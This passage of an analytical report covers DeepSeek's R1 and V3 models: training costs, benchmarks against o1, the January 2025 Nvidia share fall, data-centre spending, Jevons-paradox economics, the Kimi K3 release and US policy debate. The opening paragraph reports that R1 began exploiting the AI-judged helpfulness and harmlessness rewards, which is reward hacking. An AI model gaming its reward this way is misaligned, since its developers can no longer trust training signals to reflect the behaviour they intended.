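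To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model rather than continuing to train R1-Zero. It trained the base model on several thousand examples of reasoning written by R1-Zero and edited by people and V3 to make them readable. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language. It collected about 600,000 correct answers from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of writing and other ordinary tasks, and trained the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning included rewards for being helpful and harmless. AI models scored R1's answers on those qualities, but DeepSeek used the scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because R1 began to exploit them.

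R1-Zero could already reason well, and the later training stages mainly made the model more useful for general requests. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics test, barely above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general requests, the score rose from 24.7 for R1-Zero to 87.6 for R1.

### The $6 million figure

DeepSeek estimated its training costs by multiplying the hours its H800 chips spent on training by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figures for V3, and the later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives those for R1.

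| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: further training as a chatbot | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

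The two totals add up to about $5.87 million, and the work on R1 accounts for 5% of that. DeepSeek did not publish the R1 figure until September 2025, and CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* describes it as the company's first estimate of R1's training costs. So people who said in January that R1 had cost $6 million were quoting V3's figure. Some later counted only the work on R1. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives $300,000 as the cost of the model, although the article explains that the base model cost another $6 million or so.

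Both totals cover only the runs that produced the finished models. They leave out salaries, earlier research, failed runs and small-scale trials, including the experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that preceded R1. V3's total also omits the cost of the R1-series model from which DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability. Bank of America called the $5.58 million figure "misleading" because it left out research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The criticism is a little unfair, because DeepSeek's V3 paper stated the exclusion right after the total.

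The figures also assume that DeepSeek rented its chips, but a company that trains models regularly has to buy them or commit to them for years. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Amodei cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and puts their cost at around $1 billion, or about $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million, seven times the reported cost of the run. Amodei estimates that, if the report is right, DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as a major American AI company. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang, DeepSeek's founder, as saying that the shortage was of advanced chips and that money had never been the problem.

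Even the narrow figure is plausible, though some people doubted it. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's size should take about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. The check isn't fully independent because, although anyone can verify the model's size from its weights, only DeepSeek knows how much text it used. Still, V3's reported cost is consistent with what researchers already knew about training.

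### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. Because the company had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, it took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
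| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers. It was somewhat behind in science and far behind in factual recall. DeepSeek removed known test questions from its training data but admits that its filter could not catch reworded ones, so scores on tests from before 2024 may be too high. Ordinary users saw little difference in quality. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, after the site adjusted for style.

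The difference in price was much larger. DeepSeek charged developers $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. A question with 1,000 tokens of input and 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer would cost about 2 cents with R1 and 62 cents with o1.

A low price can mean low costs, a thin profit margin or a deliberate loss, and OpenAI's high price may have reflected a lack of competition. R1 has the same size and design as V3, so a token should cost roughly the same to produce with either, but R1's prices were twice those Willison had listed for V3 in December. This suggests that DeepSeek was not selling R1 especially cheaply by its own standards.

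DeepSeek's price advantage did not last in every comparison. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, published a study of three DeepSeek models. It found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1, the best of the three, for similar results. CAISI measured the cost of completing a task, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token.

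### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei thought V3 was the real achievement and R1 much less interesting as engineering, but he also thought V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. AI companies constantly find ways to get the same result with less computing. He guessed that these savings, together with better hardware, were cutting the cost of any given level of ability to about a quarter each year. DeepSeek finished V3 a little less than a year after Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so on that trend a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much.

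But Amodei did not think V3 was as good as Sonnet. He put it about a factor of two behind, meaning that V3's level of ability should have cost about half as much as Sonnet's to reach at any given time. Rounding the interval up to a year gives

4 × 2 = 8,

so V3 could have cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier without being unusual. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, in his words, and not the billions that people were comparing with DeepSeek's $6 million. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money but by nothing like the ratios in circulation.

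The argument depends heavily on numbers that outsiders can't check. V3 was 3.6 times cheaper than Sonnet if Sonnet cost $20 million, 5.4 times cheaper if it cost $30 million, and 9 times cheaper if it cost $50 million. Most of that range is below 8, as Amodei claimed. However, his team's published estimate from 2020 was that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 should have been about 3.4 times cheaper, so it beats the trend in all three cases. The 1.68 figure is probably too low, because it left out hardware and Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020, but his fourfold rate is still a guess.

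The factor of two is also debatable. In DeepSeek's tests, Sonnet was better at repairing software (50.8% against 42.0%), while V3 was much better on AIME (39.2% against 16.0%). Some of V3's mathematical ability came from distillation from an R1-series model, so the comparison partly mixes the old kind of training with the new. If the two models were equally good overall, the expected saving falls from 8 times to 4, and V3 was somewhat cheaper than the trend would predict if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million.

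People outside the leading companies could compare V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2024. Meta reported that training it took 30.84 million GPU hours, on better chips than DeepSeek's. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges V3 to be at least as good, with about an eleventh of the hours. A trend of fourfold savings a year would have cut the hours by less than half in the five months between the two models. V3 therefore looked extraordinary compared with Llama, even though it looked fairly ordinary given what Amodei knew about Sonnet. Meta may have been less efficient than Anthropic, but nobody could have known that from published figures.

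Amodei's estimate that V3 was 7 to 10 months behind American models is consistent with findings from the research organisation Epoch AI. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. R1 was closer, arriving about four months after OpenAI first showed o1.

Amodei also explained why R1 had arrived so quickly. He said reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so for a short time any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He guessed that making R1 from V3 had been "probably very cheap", and DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 confirmed this eight months later. The reinforcement-learning stage of M1, a model from another Chinese developer, MiniMax, took three weeks on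 512 H800s and cost $530,000, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

He expected this period to end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. But companies beyond a few American ones could still build good reasoning models. When CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier. They were still behind the American leaders.

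Amodei was not a neutral observer. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and the essay's stated purpose was to defend export controls, which he had called for a few weeks earlier. If DeepSeek's success followed the existing trend and needed tens of thousands of chips, the controls had not failed. These interests are a reason to distrust the figures that only he could supply, such as Sonnet's cost. But he praised DeepSeek's engineers and accepted its $6 million figure, and the claims that others could later check have mostly held up.

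A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, noticed that it hardly discusses R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark considered more important than R1. The reader wondered whether the big companies had already known that reinforcement learning could work without human examples, or whether Amodei was playing it down. OpenAI had not published its method for o1, so researchers elsewhere could only guess at it. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 research on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

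How much people learned from R1's release therefore depended on what they already knew. By the end of December 2024, specialists had V3's cost, the preview of R1, and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of V3 with Llama, which Willison had quoted. The January release gave them the weights, the price and a working training recipe. Leading American companies probably learned least, because they knew their own costs and already had reasoning models. Most politicians and investors were hearing all of it at once, and many of them heard a version that compared $6 million with billions.

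### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

In January 2025, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would be another explanation for the low cost. If so, DeepSeek relied on expensive work that OpenAI had paid for, and its own spending would be a poor measure of what it costs to develop a leading model from scratch.

During peer review of the Nature article, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports. DeepSeek acknowledges in the revised paper that some web pages in V3's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3, R1's base model, may have learned from those models indirectly. The company says it did not deliberately add such material in the last phase of V3's text training.

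Sun found the denial as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the article, could not be completely sure, but he pointed out that other laboratories had tried the recipe and that it seemed to work well enough without OpenAI's examples. OpenAI also kept o1's full reasoning hidden, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it, though o1's final answers could still have been useful. Because DeepSeek has not released its training data, outsiders cannot rule out deliberate copying.

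In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on a large scale. The accusations may well matter for later Chinese models, but they do not establish how DeepSeek trained R1 more than a year earlier. The established facts about R1 are fairly limited. Its base model's training data included some OpenAI model output, and its training method works without reasoning copied from another model.

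Distillation could also affect how well a model does on tasks it didn't cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a hypothesis for why Moonshot AI's 2026 model did much worse on hacking tests than its general scores would predict, but a lack of suitable training could produce the same result.

### The gap since R1

CAISI's September 2025 study was the American government's first public assessment of how far DeepSeek was behind. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in an accompanying statement that "American AI dominates". The framing was political, since CAISI belongs to his department and was carrying out an instruction in Trump's AI Action Plan, but CAISI also published its measurements. The tests compared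 R1 with American models that were months newer, so they cannot show how large the gap was in January.

CAISI later began to express the gap in months, as Epoch AI does. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | V3 and American models | 7–10 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average |
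| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Best open-weight models and best models overall | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek's own tests of V4 Pro, April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models | About 2 months |
| CAISI's tests of V4 Pro, April 2026 | V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |

The rows on open-weight models measure something slightly different, since American companies publish some open-weight models too. The last two rows describe the same model and differ because of the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were two months old. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public, and on that set V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's result on one public test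 to make sure it was running the model properly.

To combine its tests, CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the results, assuming that the chance of success depends on θ − δ. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times higher.

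The individual results varied widely. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, and the two tied at 96% on another. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of moving software between programming languages, and 32% to 71% on hacking challenges. R1's results had followed a milder version of this pattern. DeepSeek chose the tests for R1 as well, all of them public, so R1 may have matched o1 on a narrower range of tasks than it seemed to.

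The argument started again on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). It also came third on an independent index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, found that it performed well below the most recent leading models on hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

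By late November 2026, some observers expected the gap to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would still be within the range Amodei gave for V3 in the week of the Nvidia crash.

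## Share prices and spending on data centres

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0%, from about $142 to about $118. This cut the company's market value by more than $589 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, which implies a value of about $3.5 trillion the Friday before. Technology companies built more data centres despite the fall, and most of the evidence suggests that they would have done so without R1.

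### Who lost money

The companies that supply computing power lost the most. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, measured price changes from Friday's close to Monday's. The SOX, an index of semiconductor shares, fell 9.1%, while the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%. The companies in the S&P 500 were together worth roughly $50 trillion, so Nvidia alone accounted for more than two thirds of the index's fall.

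Investors also sold shares in other companies that they had expected to profit from data centres. McKenna (2025) reports in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that by mid-afternoon the power company Constellation Energy had lost 20% and its competitor Vistra more than a quarter. Oracle, one of the main investors in Stargate, was down about 15%. Hansen and Alpert (2025) report in *AI Stock Rout* that a fund of nuclear energy shares lost 11.1% over the day, while a fund of chip shares lost 9.8%.

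The biggest buyers of AI chips did much better. Alphabet fell 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%, but Amazon rose 0.2% and Meta rose 1.9%.

This pattern makes sense if investors were reacting to R1's low cost. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that R1 could mean less demand for chips, power stations and large data centres, if DeepSeek's claims were true. The news was partly good for companies that buy chips, because their costs might fall. Meta probably had the least to lose, since it already gave its models away and earned its money from advertising.

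Nvidia's shares could fall this far without anyone expecting its sales to collapse, because a share price reflects profits many years ahead. In a simple textbook model, the price is

P = D / (r − g),

where D is next year's payment to shareholders, r is the return investors demand and g is the rate at which they expect payments to grow. With invented values of r = 10% and g = 6%, the price is 25 times D. If investors lower g to 5.2%, the price is 20.8 times D, which is 17% less. So a modest loss of confidence in long-term growth would have been enough.

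Some people thought the sellers had misread the news. Nvidia said running models such as R1 requires large numbers of its chips, because a reasoning model does much of its computing while it answers. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told clients the fall was an opportunity to buy. He thought launching a competitive chatbot was a much smaller achievement than building the infrastructure behind AI.

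### How much of the fall R1 caused

These figures are unadjusted returns, so Taboga does not present them as the effect of R1. They include everything else that moved prices that day, including companies' quarterly results, and they depend on when the measurement window starts and ends. Taboga adds that R1's effect could be larger than the figures show, because other news may have pushed prices up and hidden part of it.

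Still, it is hard to think of another explanation for a one-day fall of 17% in Nvidia's shares, and the losses fell on the companies that investors would expect lower chip demand to hurt. His caution matters more for small changes, such as Meta's 1.9% or Microsoft's 2.1%, which could happen on an ordinary day.

An event study tries to remove other influences on share prices. It predicts a company's return for the days around an event from how its shares usually move with the market, then subtracts that prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary doctoral paper from Singapore Management University, applies this method to American companies over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. Its predictions use the return on the whole market and the usual differences in return between large and small companies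 and between cheap and expensive shares.

Zhao focused mainly on companies that use AI, and identified them by counting how often managers mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. At least half of the companies never mentioned it, so "high exposure" means only that managers mentioned it at least once. High-exposure companies gained 1.2% relative to the others, or about $200 billion across 733 companies. AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

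The gains did not reverse in the following month. They were larger for companies that were short of money and for those with trade secrets to protect, which fits the idea that investors valued a cheap model that companies could run on their own computers. But the same six days also included the Stargate announcement and Trump's first orders. Zhao repeated the test with companies that had talked about tariffs or the presidential election and found no similar gain, which makes politics an unlikely explanation. The test does not rule out Stargate, which may have raised suppliers' shares early in the window and hidden part of their later loss.

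A larger study shows that new models do not usually hurt shares connected with AI. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) ranked companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in the use of AI models, then examined 29 releases from five leading developers, including DeepSeek. Over the five trading days after a release, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% on average, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other known influences, though the second result is statistically weak. The study also can't isolate R1's effect, and its most exposed companies are not simply the chipmakers, as Nvidia's competitor AMD is among those with the most negative exposure.

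### What the big technology companies planned to spend

Nvidia's customers decide how many data centres to build, and their shares had hardly fallen. The four largest, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, all reported results within ten days of the crash. Each had already commented on its plans, so its statements before and after the crash can be compared.

| Company | Before 27 January 2025 | Afterwards |
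|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025 (announced 3 January) | Plan still on track (February) |
| Meta | $60–65 billion in 2025 (24 January) | No change (29 January), then $64–72 billion (30 April) |
| Alphabet | An increase on 2024, but a smaller one in percentage terms than the year before (October 2024) | About $75 billion in 2025, up from $52.5 billion (4 February) |
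| Amazon | More than the $75 billion it expected to spend in 2024 (October 2024) | About $100 billion in 2025 (6 February) |

None of the four companies reduced its plans. Microsoft had announced its spending figure before R1's release. Meta announced its own four days after, which is very little time to plan tens of billions of dollars of construction.

R1's effect on spending at Alphabet and Amazon is harder to judge, because neither had published a figure for 2025 before the crash. Alphabet's $75 billion budget surprised analysts, who had expected less than $60 billion. But the 43% increase was smaller than the 2024 increase of about 63%, which matched what the company had said in October. Amazon had said only that it would spend more. R1 could have raised either figure, but budgets of this size take months to prepare, and Alphabet announced its budget eight days after the crash and Amazon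 ten.

Meta's increase in April came late enough that R1 could have influenced it. The company attributed the increase to more data centres for AI and higher hardware prices, and did not mention DeepSeek.

One sign of caution came in February, when analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data-centre leases. People wondered whether DeepSeek was the reason. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its plans in some places but would still spend more than $80 billion that year.

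Technology executives mostly treated R1 as a reason to keep building data centres. Before American markets opened on 27 January, Satya Nadella of Microsoft posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that use of AI would soar as it became cheaper. Two days later, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it was too early to know how DeepSeek would affect infrastructure spending, but that he still expected heavy investment to give Meta an advantage. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet said that falling costs would make more uses of AI practical. Andy Jassy of Amazon said that people often assume cheaper technology reduces total spending, but that this had never happened with cloud computing.

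These answers were predictable from people who had just committed about $320 billion between them and had to defend the spending to shareholders. The answers may still be right, but Nadella and Zuckerberg already had their spending plans when they gave them.

### Nvidia's recovery

Nvidia's shares rose by more than 8% the next day, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*. After the 17% fall, that left them about 10% below Friday's price. By the middle of 2025 they were above $164, around 15% higher than before the crash, and in July Nvidia became the first public company worth more than $4 trillion, according to *Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations* (2025). American tariffs had caused a sharp fall in share prices generally in April, so the time Nvidia took to recover is a poor guide to how long investors worried about DeepSeek.

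Revenue is better evidence than share prices of what customers were buying. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. It has grown faster since, with Nvidia announcing $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that. The company expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

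Customers' spending plans have grown too. Jassy said in July 2026 that Amazon would spend $220 billion that year and still be short of capacity, according to *There's not enough AI*, a post on the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz's blog. That is more than twice the figure Amazon gave in the week after the crash. Nvidia's shares fell because investors feared that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. That fear has so far turned out to be wrong, though this doesn't show that R1 caused the growth.

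### Does cheaper AI need more chips?

The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Efficient engines were cheaper to run, so people used them for many more things. Nadella was predicting that AI chips would follow the same pattern.

The prediction that demand for chips will rise requires use to grow by more than efficiency does. This is a stronger claim than that use will grow at all, since almost anything sells better when its price falls. Suppose new methods let each chip produce ten times as many tokens. People would need twice as many chips if they wanted 20 times as many tokens, but only half as many chips if they wanted five times as many tokens.

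Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, the number of tokens people buy at price p is

Q = k × p^(−e),

where k is a constant. Total spending is the price times that quantity:

p × Q = k × p^(1 − e).

Spending therefore rises when the price falls only if e is greater than 1. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses the same condition to define the Jevons paradox for AI. R1's price per token was about one twenty-seventh of o1's. If all prices had fallen that far, the results would have been very different for different elasticities:

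| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 times as many | 81% lower |
| 1.0 | 27 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 38 times as many | 39% higher |
| 1.5 | 140 times as many | 5 times as high |

The best available estimates of the price elasticity of demand are just above the dividing line of 1. They come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, in which Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell the same open-weight model there and change their prices at different times. The researchers used these day-to-day differences to estimate the elasticities, and concluded that there was little room for a Jevons effect in the short run.

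Even this estimate may overstate the support for Nadella's view. When one seller cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other sellers of the same model, which raises that seller's sales but not total use. The elasticity of the whole market is therefore probably lower than estimated.

The argument for a Jevons effect is stronger over longer periods. People who can buy cheap tokens eventually build different products, a change that a study of daily price changes would miss. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* gives this change the most weight, because an AI agent may call a model many times to complete one task. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model uses an outside tool, a sign of such agents, grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to 52% by April 2026.

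Taboga thinks the Jevons paradox did occur, and he cites Nvidia's revenue and the growth in tokens on OpenRouter.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models from four American developers (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four developers are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their closed models lost most of their share in the first half of 2026, but people still used them 39 times as much in July 2026 as in the week R1 came out. So, at least on OpenRouter, cheap open-weight models did not shrink the business that American data centres serve. Taboga compares this to the 1990s, when free web-server software helped create the commercial internet and, with it, a much larger market for paid databases and cloud computing.

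OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, according to Borri and colleagues, and mostly serves developers. Part of its growth must come from customers who used to buy elsewhere. Tokens are a rough measure of computing, since a small model needs much less computing per token than a large one. By 2026 a large share of OpenRouter's tokens were repeated text that the seller had stored and did not have to process again.

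Demirer and colleagues found that the average price people paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, although the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Customers mostly used the savings to move to better models. Use on OpenRouter grew about 14-fold in the year after R1 without a clear fall in the average price per token, so something other than cheaper tokens must explain much of the growth. Better models and new products such as coding agents are the obvious candidates. The price of a given level of ability did fall, but the effect of lower prices is difficult to separate from the effect of better models.

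Supporters of the Jevons argument were therefore right that demand would rise, and they may be right about why. But nobody has shown how much of the growth came from lower prices, and R1 was only one of many reasons prices fell.

### Kimi K3: a second Chinese surprise

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eighteen months after R1. American share indices fell by almost exactly as much as they had in January 2025, but different companies suffered. Taboga compares the two windows:

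| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

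Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, had the largest losses. Zhipu had the best open-weight model until K3 arrived, and MiniMax competed in a similar part of the market. Both depend heavily on selling models. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have large businesses in cloud computing, shopping or games, and their shares hardly moved. Futures contracts linked to the unlisted OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, but these figures are unreliable because few people trade the contracts.

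Investors learned much less about the cost of AI from K3 than from R1. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also generated about twice as many tokens as the typical model, which offset part of its price advantage. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with Sol, a saving of 29%, but K3 was only about half as fast. xAI's Grok 4.5 performed less well on the same tests but cost only $640 to run. Taboga concludes that K3's release showed there was another strong competitor at existing prices, whereas R1's had suggested that AI might need far less computing.

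The July figures measure one model's effect even less reliably. Investors were already selling chip shares that week, the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again, and companies were reporting results. Those events could explain all of Nvidia's 4.6% fall, but they can hardly explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value while Alibaba lost less than 1%.

Within days Moonshot, whose model was near the front of the field, had to stop accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough computing power to serve them. The shortage counted against the conclusion, drawn from R1, that chips mattered less than people had thought.

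American developers released new models soon afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came out a few days after K3 and overtook it on the independent index where K3 had placed third, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and efficient model. Nobody can train a leading model in a few days, so K3 can at most have changed the launch dates. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, but Taboga knows of no public evidence for this. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small Luna model by 80% but left Sol's price unchanged. K3 competed with Sol, so it may have had nothing to do with the cut.

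### The debate in Washington after Kimi K3

K3 also restarted an argument about Chinese open-weight models. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks after K3 and a new model from Alibaba. But the British and American testing institutes later found K3 well behind on hacking tasks. Officials were asking how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow.

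On 24 July, Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI developers, published an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Taboga, it warned that blanket bans would deny companies cheap models, reduce competition and slow the spread of AI. Nvidia had an obvious interest, because people need chips to run open-weight models wherever the models come from. The support of developers who compete with these models is more surprising. Many of them also publish open-weight models, and may have feared that a ban would later extend to their own.

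A narrower bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from countries such as China, with some exceptions, but it had not passed Congress by August 2026. So a Chinese model that seemed closer to the American ones than R1 had been did not quickly lead to a ban, and much of the American industry argued against one.

### What the two cases imply for the three accounts

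Investors sold Nvidia's shares after R1 because they concluded that AI could be built at lower cost, with less computing. On the shock account, investors and companies learned instead that China was catching up. But that lesson alone should have raised Nvidia's shares, because a country that fears losing a race buys more chips. The reaction to K3 supports the cost explanation. K3 seemed to bring China closer to the United States than R1 had, but it offered no comparable saving in computing, and Nvidia lost much less market value.

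But by July 2026 investors had watched chip sales grow for eighteen months, and they may have learned not to sell Nvidia shares when a Chinese company releases a good model. That would also explain the smaller fall, even if the two models did not differ.

The limited-effects account best fits the changes in share prices. Investors learned something new from R1, and some companies' shares fell sharply while others rose. The continuity account is stronger for spending on data centres, because the four big companies had decided to spend more before the crash and then increased their spending further.

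The verdict on R1's effect on American infrastructure spending is "justified". R1 gave executives a new argument, that cheaper AI would increase demand, for plans they had largely made already. The evidence for "hastened" is the figures from Alphabet and Amazon in February and Meta's increase in April, but all of these can be adequately explained without R1. The four companies all increased their spending together, which is consistent with a common cause, but that cause was already at work in October 2024, three months before R1.

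## American rhetoric and domestic AI rules

American rhetoric about the AI race with China was a poor guide to which rules changed in 2025. Politicians and companies cited R1 in support of many policies, most of which they had already wanted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against one of them, a moratorium on state AI laws, and California and New York passed AI safety laws despite years of warnings that such laws would help China. Several governments also banned DeepSeek from official devices, which they had little reason to do before January.

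### Race talk before R1

Schmidt's commission and the campaign against California's SB 1047 had both used China as an argument well before R1. The argument was also common in Congress. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses repeatedly put forward three ideas, which senators echoed: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies were building it around American values while rivals built it around theirs. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism". Democrats ran these hearings, and one of them, Chris Coons, worried that AI developed in China would reinforce the Chinese Communist Party's values.

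Critics had already used the argument against Biden's executive order on AI. In the summer of 2024, the Washington Examiner reported their warning that the order put American dominance over rivals like China at risk. Biden used similar language in his farewell address on 15 January 2025, which Abiri quotes. He asked for safeguards on AI but insisted that "America — not China" must lead its development.

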